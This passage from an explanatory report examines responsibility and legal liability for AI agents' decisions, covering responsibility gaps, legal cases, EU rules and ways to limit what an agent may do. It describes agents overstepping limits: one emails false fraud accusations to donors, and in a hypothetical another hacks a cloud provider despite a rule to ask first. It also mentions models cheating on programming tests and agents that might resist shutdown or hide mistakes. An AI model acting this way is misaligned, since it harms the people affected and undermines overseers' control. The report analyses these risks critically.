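Under the second possibility, Tigard comes close to conceding Matthias's conclusion. They would agree that nobody is responsible and disagree only about whether that matters. The woman may be wrong to demand a culprit. But unlike a flood victim, she can reasonably expect an explanation and her €4,000, because a company chose to use the agent and makes money from it.

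Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make room for this by dividing responsibility into four kinds, each of which can go missing separately:

| Kind of responsibility | What is missing in the funeral case | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: deserving blame | Nobody intended or foresaw this closure | Someone who understands the agent's limits and knows that she will answer for it |
| Moral accountability: explaining oneself to others | The employee who takes the woman's call can't tell her why it happened | Records of the evidence and notes behind each closure, and staff who understand them |
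| Public accountability: explaining official decisions to a public forum | Nothing, because the company is private; a benefits agency with the same agent might be unable to explain it to a court | Officials, not just suppliers, who can explain the system |
| Active responsibility: preventing harm in the first place | The designers thought about catching fraudsters and not about honest customers | Making wrongful closures part of somebody's job |

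The remedies don't substitute for one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on software that explains an agent's decisions, because being able to explain an event afterwards doesn't mean anyone could have prevented it. Compensation might satisfy the woman but leave the designers as careless as before.

The division also exposes a weakness in step 1. Control and foresight are plausible conditions for blaming someone, but not for asking her to explain. The manager can investigate a closure she never expected, report what went wrong and put it right. So even if Matthias is correct about blame, it doesn't follow that nobody is accountable.

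### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps can be good because they ease the burden of tragic choices, where every option violates a serious obligation. A doctor with two dying patients and time to save only one will fail somebody whatever she does, and may feel guilty for years. Letting a machine choose would spare her some of that burden, but only if society accepts that nobody takes full responsibility for the result.

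The agent got a fact wrong when it closed the woman's account, so the closure was not a tragic choice, and nobody gains morally from leaving the error unexplained. A real conflict does lie behind the closure, over how many honest customers a company may lock out to stop one fraudster. But a company that left that question to its agent would have made a policy without having to defend it.

Even in the doctor's case, delegation benefits the person who would otherwise have chosen, while the family of the patient who died may still want a human to tell them why. People may also hand over choices that are merely uncomfortable, as some participants in the donation experiments seem to have done to escape responsibility. Danaher doesn't claim that every responsibility gap is welcome, and his argument works best when the options are irreconcilable and those affected have agreed to the procedure beforehand.

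### When nobody could have expected the harm

Fraud checks have always flagged some honest customers, so wrongful closure is a familiar kind of harm. Suppose the agent also emails all 80 donors to warn them that the woman is a suspected fraudster. The company had given it an email tool so that it could ask customers for documents. The developer had just released a model that took more initiative, and the supplier of the memory software had let the agent read notes from another agent that sends out scam warnings. The manager knew about neither change, and each was harmless by itself.

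Several replies to Matthias are now weaker. The manager accepted a risk of wrongful closures, but it is less clear that she accepted a risk of false accusations. The comparison with a dog's owner also fits badly, because different people chose the agent, trained it and supervised it. Philosophers and political scientists call this the *problem of many hands*, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that companies and bureaucracies had it long before machine learning.

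Kiener (2025) argues, against Matthias, that AI leaves many people responsible for a harm. This may well be true here, but it could be little comfort to the woman, because the developer, the supplier, the manager and the reviewer can each say that their contribution was small and that the others should answer for the harm first.

Responsibility that someone accepted in advance holds up better because it never depended on foresight. The duty to explain also holds up better, since the company can still find out how the emails came about. Danaher's reply is no more relevant than before.

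Whether a harm was foreseeable also depends on how specifically one describes it. Hardly anyone would have predicted that a fraud agent would write to the donors of a funeral collection. But after the incidents of 2025 and 2026, a manager should expect that an agent might use a tool for an unintended purpose. Each publicised incident makes it harder for the next company to claim surprise. Responsibility gaps should therefore shrink, unless agents keep causing new kinds of harm as fast as people learn about the old ones.

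### Blaming the nearest person

The company might instead blame the reviewer. Suppose that after automatic closure began, one of her duties was to watch a screen on which 100 closures a day scrolled past. The log shows that the woman's account appeared there and that the reviewer did nothing.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes this kind of misplaced blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with because of automation. The pilots made serious errors, but blaming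 only them ignores why they were so badly placed to cope.

The person nearest to an accident sometimes deserves part of the blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss the crash in which an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian after its sensing system failed. Prosecutors charged the operator on board, but not the company. Investigators had found that she was looking at her phone, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. But people at Uber with more control than she had decided to give her a monotonous job in which attention predictably lapses.

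A responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone can occur in the same case. For example, managers may say that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, while a reviewer takes the blame because she was the last human involved. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, citing Danaher, note that a lack of culprits can increase the desire for a scapegoat.

The reviewer's own approvals taught the agent to distrust funeral appeals, which further complicates her position. Each approval was right for the case in front of her, and she may not have known that the agent would generalise from it. If she didn't, it would be unfair to blame her for the resulting rule. She would bear more of the responsibility if the company had told her that her approvals were also training the agent, and had given her time to consider what they would teach it.

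### How observers divide the blame

Experiments suggest that people do tend to blame the human. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The funeral case resembles the second situation, since the agent closed the wrong account and the reviewer failed to notice.

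Delegating also protects the person who delegates. In *Shifting the Blame*, an experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), one player could divide money fairly or unfairly, or let a second player decide. Both players were human, so the people who lost out could punish either one. When the second player chose the unfair division, they punished mainly that player, although the first had chosen to delegate.

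In a laboratory experiment, *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) found that decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than by delegating to another person. One might expect the opposite, since with a machine there is no other person to punish. On this evidence, a manager who delegated a job to a machine would be punished less than if she had given it to a careless clerk.

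The lending game described earlier suggests the opposite, but its borrowers judged the lender's effort rather than dividing blame for a harm. None of these experiments used an agent that had learned from the people it worked with. They also measure whom people blame, which doesn't establish who deserves it. But they suggest that a company that lets public opinion assign blame will often protect its managers and shift blame onto its reviewers.

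### Consequences for the machine

A clerk about to close a grieving woman's account might hesitate for fear of being fired over a mistake. DeBardeleben argues that an AI agent has no such reason to hesitate. It may predict that the woman will be upset and that the company will have to apologise, but it doesn't anticipate consequences for itself. Engineers can retrain, restrict or shut down the agent afterwards, but it had no career or reputation at stake when it acted. DeBardeleben calls this *accountability asymmetry*, meaning that accountability can influence the people and organisations around the agent but not the agent itself at the moment it decides.

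One objection is that the same is true of autopilots and medical devices, and society handles those by holding companies responsible. DeBardeleben partly agrees but replies that a penalty after the event prevents nothing by itself. The company has to turn its fear of penalties into limits that apply before the agent acts, such as a day's delay before an account closes.

A more serious objection is that fear of consequences is only one way to produce good behaviour, and training may work as well or better. Some models never cheated on the impossible programming tasks described earlier, although they had nothing to lose. Michigan's fraud investigators had jobs and reputations to lose, and still confirmed thousands of false accusations. So the idea that an agent must have something at stake before anyone can trust it seems wrong.

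One difference remains, and it matters most for adaptive agents. A clerk's fear of disgrace also restrains her in situations that nobody has listed. Nobody has to forbid her to email 80 donors, because she can imagine the trouble it would cause her. A trained agent may have equally general scruples, but other models cheated on those same programming tasks every time, so a company can't assume its own agent has them.

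Developers might one day build agents that care about their own future. DeBardeleben doubts that this would help, because such an agent might resist shutdown or hide its mistakes to keep its authority. Employees hide mistakes for much the same reason. An agent that feared the consequences of closing the wrong account might check more carefully first, but it would also have a motive to delete the note about funeral appeals before anyone read it.

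## Who answers in law for an agent's decision

A court can order someone to pay for a harm without deciding whether anyone is morally to blame for it. It can't order an AI agent to pay, because an agent isn't a legal person and owns nothing. An injured person must therefore sue a human being, a company or a public body, and what she must prove depends on the kind of claim. Most of the rules are older than AI agents, and some fit adaptive agents badly.

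### Whether a company can disown its agent

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a dispute over a chatbot's advice. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Another page of the website ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

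Air Canada argued before a small claims tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

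The decision doesn't make companies automatically liable for what their software tells people. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence. Small-claims decisions also don't bind other courts, and Air Canada argued its case poorly, relying on contract terms it never showed the tribunal. But the central point should still apply to the retailer's refund agent, because the retailer chose to let the agent speak and act for it.

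California has put the same idea into law. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed an earlier draft in *AB 316* (2025). It called this defence theoretical and doubted that anyone had used it in California. TechNet, an industry group, feared that the bill would make companies liable without fault. The committee replied that the bill left the basis of liability unchanged.

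The final law is weaker than that draft. The committee quoted colleagues who thought the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. Legislators then added a clause that lets defendants present evidence about foreseeability, causation and the fault of others. A retailer in California therefore can't argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. With an adaptive agent these arguments are nearly the same, and courts will have to work out how to distinguish them.

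A company may also want to escape a contract that its software made. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the country's leading case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a glitch at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, trading software sold one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted the trades undone, arguing that B2C2 must have known they were a mistake. The majority of the court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the software. He had known of no mistake, so the trades stood. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen an obvious error.

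Both approaches have problems with AI agents. The programmer of an adaptive agent may never have imagined the deal it makes, so what they knew when they wrote the program reveals little. The dissenting judge's test avoids this problem, but it would leave companies less sure which of their agents' contracts will hold.

### Proving that somebody was careless

Outside contracts, the usual claim is negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in its position, and so caused a loss that wasn't too remote. IMDA convened more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and industry representatives, including people from OpenAI, Google and Meta, to test these requirements on a hypothetical case.

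Alice's personal assistant is an AI agent that can operate a web browser. She keeps her name, phone number and card details in a document with a cloud provider, and has told the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact. She asks it to book a popular class when booking opens at midnight. At midnight the cloud provider is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document. According to its reasoning log, the agent considered asking Alice, concluded that she was asleep and that the class would soon be full, and decided to break into the provider's servers. The break-in causes further downtime and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves.

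The cloud provider and its customers could sue several parties. IMDA's group kept Alice in the role of user, though it briefly considered treating her as a *deployer*, the party that puts an agent to work for its own purposes. The table adds an employer in that role, in case Alice had used the assistant at work:

| Defendant | What it controlled | Argument against it | Its likely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
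| Alice, the user | Her instructions and the data she shared | She left an agent with broad powers to work while she slept | She told it to ask first, and an ordinary user can't watch it all night |
| Her employer, if it deployed the assistant | The permitted tasks, access and monitoring | It allowed an agent with open web access for minor errands | Booking a class looked harmless |
| The company that built the assistant | Testing, restrictions and approval features | Its agent could simply ignore the rule about asking | It warned users about unexpected actions |
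| The model's developer | Training, safety tests and built-in safeguards | The model broke the law to finish an errand | It couldn't anticipate every product built on its model |

The duty of care is already uncertain. IMDA's group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the actors could foreseeably harm strangers. But a duty also requires *proximity*, a sufficiently close relationship between the parties. The company that built the assistant had no such relationship with the people whose documents leaked, and if it owed them a duty, it might owe one to everyone on the internet. The counterargument is that companies design these products for large-scale use and already have to repair security flaws that endanger strangers.

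The company's terms make Alice responsible for whatever the agent does, but they don't settle who is liable to the cloud provider's other customers, who never agreed to those terms. This disclaimer may still affect what the company owes Alice. IMDA's group worried that if every supplier disclaims every risk, the user will bear them all.

The reasoning log is evidence about causation. If it shows that the agent knew about Alice's rule and overrode it, better instructions from her would probably have made no difference, which helps her case and hurts those of the company and the developer. But a court that relied on the log would be trusting the agent's own account of its reasons, which nobody can fully verify.

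The last requirement is that the harm not be too remote. A defendant is liable only for types of harm that were reasonably foreseeable, though the exact way the harm came about needn't have been. IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. Its owner may not have foreseen the theft, but could certainly have foreseen that a trading agent might lose people money. This rule helps claimants a great deal, because adaptive agents often cause ordinary kinds of harm in surprising ways.

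Some of IMDA's group nevertheless saw hacking as an abnormal escalation from booking a class. Others replied that everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, so the unexpected is foreseeable. That reply goes too far, since it would make every harm foreseeable and the requirement would exclude nothing. A narrower and more convincing argument is that an assistant that holds card details and can act on any website might well expose data or money, whatever route it takes. OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face, two months after the paper appeared, makes a break-in harder to dismiss as unimaginable, although OpenAI was testing that system's hacking skills at the time.

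If everyone in the example took reasonable care, the victims get nothing. A *strict liability* rule, under which a defendant pays even if it was not careless, would prevent this. IMDA's group discussed making one company pay the victims first and recover shares from the others later. Critics objected that harms from agents can spread without limit, and that strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike. Supporters answered that even careful companies chose to sell something they knew was unpredictable. The group discussed compromises, such as capping the amount or limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, but most members thought existing law could deal with many cases.

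### When the product itself is defective

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain kinds of damage caused by defective products, so the claimant doesn't have to show carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The directive counts software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet.

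Under European Union law, courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning after its release affects its safety. According to the law's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Recitals aren't binding, but judges use them to interpret the articles.

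Suppose a European clinic uses an agent like those in Utah's pilots to renew prescriptions. Over a year, the agent learns from quick approvals to skip its question about other drugs. It then renews a blood thinner for a woman who has started taking a painkiller that increases the risk of bleeding, and she ends up in hospital. The manufacturer might argue that the agent was safe when it was sold. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose later, but not if the defect comes from software within its control. It has control as long as it can still supply updates, as most manufacturers of agents can.

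The learning may also count as a *substantial modification* if it changes the agent enough. The law then treats the agent as newly supplied on the day of the change, which restarts the ten-year limit on claims. A clinic that substantially modified the agent outside the manufacturer's control and then put it into service would take on a manufacturer's liability.

It is less clear how these rules apply to an agent's notes. The Directive covers software, updates and, in a recital, machine-learning algorithms, but the notes are stored text that builds up at the clinic. The manufacturer could argue that the clinic's doctors taught the agent to skip the question. The better reading seems to be that the agent's design was defective from the start if a few quick approvals could switch off a safety question, but no court has decided this.

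Another possible defence for the manufacturer is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, including knowledge that became accessible while the manufacturer still controlled the product. Since researchers have published experiments in which harmless notes made agents less cautious, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that this general kind of defect was undiscoverable. Countries may exclude the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will keep excluding it, while Germany retains it except for genetic engineering.

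The Directive's biggest limitation is the damage it covers. It protects only natural persons, and only against some losses:

| Harm from a defective agent | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The clinic's patient suffers internal bleeding | Yes |
| An assistant deletes someone's family photos | Yes, but there may be no financial loss if she can restore them for free |
| A coding agent deletes a customer's business records | No, because the data is for professional use |
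| A refund agent wrongly refuses $30 | No, because the loss is purely economic |
| Alice's assistant exposes strangers' documents | No, because data leaks fall under data protection law |
| The cloud provider loses income during the downtime | No, because it is a company |

Most of the harms from office agents are in the lower rows of the table, so the new regime will matter more for agents that give medical advice or control physical equipment than for those that pay invoices, unless national law offers another claim. But where the regime covers the damage, a manufacturer can't use its contract terms to exclude or limit what it owes the injured person.

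The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and member states had until 9 December to write them into national law. Northern Ireland has the same deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. With less than four months left, only three countries had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve had draft laws, by Reed Smith's count. The delays matter because an injured person generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company.

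### Duties before anything goes wrong

Liability law mostly applies after a harm, whereas the EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties beforehand. Under the Act, an AI system must operate with some autonomy, meaning some independence from human involvement. Adaptiveness after deployment, described in a recital as a capacity for self-learning that lets the system change while in use, is optional. An invoice agent that keeps nothing from one task to the next can therefore still be an AI system under the Act.

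The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) uses "adaptivity" more broadly. The term covers systems that developers train once as well as those that keep learning, because training can give a system abilities that its programmers didn't directly envisage. By this definition, the invoice agent is adaptive on its first day, before it has saved any notes. The white paper links adaptivity to the difficulty of explaining a system's results, and autonomy to the difficulty of assigning responsibility for them. It gave existing regulators five principles to apply, including accountability and the ability to contest a decision, but created no new legal duties.

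The AI Act's strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide on public benefits. The retailer's refund agent and the invoice agent normally wouldn't be high-risk. The agent that closed the funeral collector's account probably wouldn't be either, because the Act's credit assessment category excludes systems used to detect financial fraud. Software that only follows rules written by people isn't an AI system under the Act, so a simple averaging formula like Robodebt's might not be covered.

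The *provider* of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt and deVadoss would also require that overseers have enough time to prevent harm. They argue that legal duties should depend on who delegated authority to the system, not on whether a human nominally supervises it. Their approach would help the reviewer with 300 cases a day, whose employer could meet the competence and authority requirements and still leave her no chance to use either.

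A high-risk system must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, and must pass another after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. For example, the provider of a benefits agent could document that the agent will adjust how often it asks for payslips, and within what limits. If the agent instead began to reject claims that lacked payslips, the provider could need a new assessment.

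This rule is sensible for small, bounded adjustments but less helpful for the kind of adaptability that makes agents valuable. A provider can't describe in advance how an agent will respond to circumstances nobody has foreseen. It could describe the permitted changes very broadly, which would make the assessment nearly meaningless, or narrowly, in which case ordinary learning would repeatedly trigger new assessments. Regulators will have to decide how broad a description they accept. The Act also requires providers to reduce the risk that a system learns from its own biased outputs, a problem illustrated by the refund agent's notes about grateful customers.

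None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for most uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The delay also affects people who want compensation. The AI Act provides for fines but gives victims no general right to damages. Under the product liability rules, however, courts presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. Until the high-risk duties apply, an injured person can't rely on a breach of them to trigger this presumption.

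### What the person affected can demand

The customer whose account an agent has closed may want a human to review her case more than she wants damages. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on the contract or her consent, she can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

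The word "solely" leaves the loophole that Green criticised, which is to have a human sign each decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a lender refused her one. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the score, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

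The same reasoning could apply to an agent that advises a bank to close accounts, if the bank's staff nearly always agree. The outcome is less certain if the agent and the staff belong to the same company, because *SCHUFA* concerned two companies. A court would then probably examine whether the staff really considered each case, so evidence of their workload would matter.

People also have a right to information about how the decision was made. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. Companies that use agents may find this difficult, since they can't simply pass on the agent's own explanation.

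The UK has relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits significant automated decisions as long as the company tells the people affected and lets them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information, such as data about health or religion. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which should make it harder for a company to rely on an employee who approves decisions without reviewing them. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to let companies use the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision.

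All these rights apply only if the decision is significant. Closing a bank account probably qualifies, but refusing $30 for a lamp almost certainly doesn't. An agent that makes ten thousand small, wrong refusals may therefore do a lot of harm in total, yet no single customer would have a right to human review.

### When the decision-maker is the state

Public officials can usually act only under powers that a statute gives them, so courts may have to ask whether an official made a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer asked the tax office to waive the interest on his debt. An officer entered some details into a template for bulk letters and didn't check the result. The letter invited the taxpayer to settle by paying about A$839,000, which it described as including interest. He paid, and the tax office later told him that he still owed most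 of the interest.

The Federal Court's majority sided with the tax office. They held that a decision required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer had never concluded that he would waive the interest, so the letter did not express a decision. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change now that automated systems produce outcomes without human thought, and that a person who receives such a letter should be able to rely on it.

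In Moffatt's case, by contrast, the airline had to pay for what its chatbot wrote. The results differ partly because a company can bind itself by what it tells customers, whereas courts hesitate to let a mistaken letter change what a statute requires people to pay. But the majority's reasoning would be troubling if courts applied it widely to agents. If no official forms a conclusion about a benefit claim, an agent's refusal might not be a decision that the claimant can challenge in the usual way.

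Legislators can avoid this by treating the computer's output as an official's decision. Australia's social security law does so for decisions by computer programs that the responsible official has arranged to use. Such a rule settles who made the decision, but not whether anyone considered the facts the law requires an official to consider.

The Robodebt royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government, and the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on one in November 2024. From 10 December 2026, narrower amendments to the Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when computer programs use personal information to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. People can learn from this disclosure that an agent may be involved, but not why it decided against them.

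### What a claimant would still find hard to prove

Moffatt could win without a lawyer because a screenshot showed exactly what the chatbot had promised. A person whom an agent refuses often has only the refusal as evidence. She doesn't know which instructions, notes and model produced it, and any of them may have changed by the time she sues. Even the company may not be able to reproduce the decision, particularly if it kept poor records.

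Even with full records, the problem of many hands might prevent her from showing whose mistake caused the harm. Some of IMDA's group thought courts could handle this as they handle other accidents with several causes. Others thought it nearly impossible to identify what went wrong inside a system that learned its behaviour from data, because there is no agreed standard for how much training data is enough or how varied it should be. In a negligence claim, she also needs a standard for reasonable safeguards, and none has yet emerged for general-purpose agents.

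The EU's product liability rules make this much easier for the injuries they cover. If the claimant shows that her case is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence in a form she can understand. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, she only has to show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. To qualify, she doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can still rebut each presumption.

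The woman with internal bleeding could therefore win by showing that the agent probably should have asked about her painkillers, without finding the note from which it learned not to ask. But courts haven't yet settled what counts as "excessively difficult". Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording, which may conflict with the Directive. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

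The funeral collector has no such help, because her loss is purely economic. She can demand a human review under data protection law and perhaps sue for breach of contract, but to win damages for negligence she would have to prove what the company should have done differently. Courts sometimes fill gaps in the evidence. When Air Canada offered no proof of what the bereavement fare would have been, the tribunal assumed that the proof would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. If more courts drew that conclusion when a company couldn't show how its agent had reached a decision, the company would lose the case because of its poor records, rather than the customer. IMDA's group suggested record-keeping requirements, presumptions in the claimant's favour and quicker procedures for consumers, since few people will hire an expert to examine an AI agent in a dispute over a $30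 lamp.

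## How to set and change the limits of an agent's authority

A company can avoid some of these disputes by deciding in advance what its agent may do and recording who set those limits. It also has to revisit them as the agent changes.

### Decisions to keep for people

*Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (Robbins, 2020) proposes restricting machines to descriptions and leaving evaluations to people. A machine that analyses a camera image could report a man and a black bag, but it should not call the man "bad" or "suspicious". Philosophers call "suspicious" a *thick* evaluative term because it combines a description (someone loitering alone in a ski mask) with a negative judgement, whereas "bad" is *thin* because it contains only the judgement. The machine could report "loitering" and "solitary", and a person would decide whether that makes the man suspicious.

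Robbins's reason, which he develops in *What machines shouldn’t do*, is that an evaluation implies something about how the world ought to be. An opaque machine would choose which facts justify the evaluation, and people might not notice if it chose badly, for example by treating black people as suspicious. A person can, however, check a description. *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (Schneier on Security, 2025) similarly separates questions of fact, such as whether a tumour is cancerous, from questions about the right thing to do.

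For the refund agent, "the customer was in hospital for two weeks" is a description and "her delay was excusable" is an evaluation. Under Robbins's rule, an employee would have to decide every disputed refund, and the retailer would lose most of the benefit of an adaptable agent. The retailer could make some evaluations in advance, such as deciding that any hospital stay excuses a late return. The agent would then just have to establish the facts, but this works only for excuses the retailer has thought of.

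Descriptions can also contain judgements. "Loitering" suggests the man has no good reason to be there, while "waiting" could describe the same behaviour. Robbins's argument is conceptual, and he doesn't test it on people or machines. It is most convincing when the evaluation itself does serious harm, as when a payment company labels a customer a fraudster.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, describe five levels of autonomy based on how much control people give up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels the model chooses tools and decides when to continue, and at the top it writes and runs new code beyond any limits set in advance. They reviewed products and research against 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. Some benefits grew with autonomy, but so did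 many risks, and they found no clear benefit from full autonomy. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people found the error by comparing different warning systems.

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed existing literature rather than running an experiment, and the example of a nuclear alarm is weak evidence about decisions such as refunds. Their conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because it allows an agent a lot of freedom as long as people keep some limits that it can't override. GPT-6 Astra, for example, wrote and ran its own programs in the maze game, but inside a sandbox that people had set up, so it arguably wasn't fully autonomous by their definition.

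The strongest reply is that refusing to delegate has drawbacks too. Suppose the retailer's staff decide 4% of complaints wrongly and the agent only 2%. With 1,000 complaints a day, leaving the decisions to staff would cause 20 extra mistakes a day, and customers would wait longer. This is a good argument against a general ban on delegation, but it is weaker when a mistake can't be undone. It also doesn't address the view that when a decision will gravely affect someone, she deserves to have a person consider her case, even if a machine would be more accurate.

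Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose a written record in which developers must compare these drawbacks before they build an agent and state how much better than the current process it has to be. For an agent that prepares hospital patients for discharge, the target might be to cut delays by 20% over 90 cases. Some conditions rule out an agent regardless of its benefits, such as a fixed procedure that already works well, results that nobody can verify, or actions that are irreversible or high-stakes.

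Read literally, the condition about high stakes would also exclude the hospital agent. Arora and colleagues accept that agent because a clinician has to approve the discharge. The condition therefore makes more sense applied to single steps than to whole jobs, since an agent can prepare a decision that only a person may complete.

### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, offer a more exact way to set limits. An agent's *delegation envelope* is the set of actions it may take without asking. An action belongs in the envelope only if it meets four conditions:

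| Condition | What has to be clear | The refund for the cracked lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | What the request asks for | The customer wants her money back, not a new lamp |
| Evidence | Whether the facts come from acceptable, current sources | The agent has the order record, a photograph and this year's refund policy |
| Procedure | Whether the agent is using a permitted method | It has checked for an earlier refund and will pay the original card |
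| Institutional authority | Whether this agent may take this action | The refund is $30 and the agent's limit is $200 |

An agent can be competent and still fail one of these conditions. Armesto and Kolb mention a travel agent that finds a cheaper flight but relies on an outdated company policy, and a legal assistant that drafts a correct clause but has no authority to send it.

In the main example, an employee asks an agent to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved. The agent may put a domestic fare on hold if it costs no more than $200 extra, but it must ask before changing an international trip. A hold is useful because the airline can release it. Similarly, the retailer could let its agent reserve a replacement table without shipping it.

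An agent often can't be certain that all four conditions hold, so Armesto and Kolb require a minimum probability, which rises with the severity of the action. The refund agent could have three tiers, with illustrative thresholds:

| Size of refund | Required confidence that all four conditions hold | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 | 90% | Pays, or asks the customer for more evidence if it is less confident |
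| $50 to $200 | 98% | Pays, or asks an employee if it is less confident |
| Above $200 | No level is enough | Prepares the case for an employee to decide |

These thresholds are stricter than they look. If the agent is 97% sure of each of four independent conditions, it is only 89% sure that all four hold (0.97⁴), so it couldn't refund even the $30 lamp without more evidence. To be 98% sure overall, it would need to be about 99.5% sure of each.

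The thresholds are useful only if the probabilities are accurate. Dykstra (2026) warns in *Accountable partial understanding* that current AI systems' expressed confidence is only weakly related to their reliability. The retailer should therefore check the agent's estimates against a few hundred old cases. When the agent is 98% confident, it should be right about 98% of the time.

Armesto and Kolb also count unnecessary questions as errors, because an agent that refers every case to a person is safe but unusable. They acknowledge that an authorised action may still be wrong. An agent that stays within its envelope will apply the retailer's policy even if that policy is unfair.

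They haven't tested the proposal, and both are executives at a software company that develops related products. They suggest an experiment that would change one condition at a time, for example by making a document out of date, and count how often agents act without authority. It would also compare agents given explicit conditions with agents given only more time to think.

### Limits on the total

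Limits on single payments don't limit the total, as with the 400 small exceptions described earlier. The refund agent could make 1,000 refunds of $40 and spend $40,000 without leaving its lowest tier.

Armesto and Kolb therefore require the whole sequence of actions to satisfy rules about total risk, the order of steps and the separation of duties, in addition to requiring that each step be permitted. For example, a company may let someone draft a payment or approve one, but not do both for the same payment.

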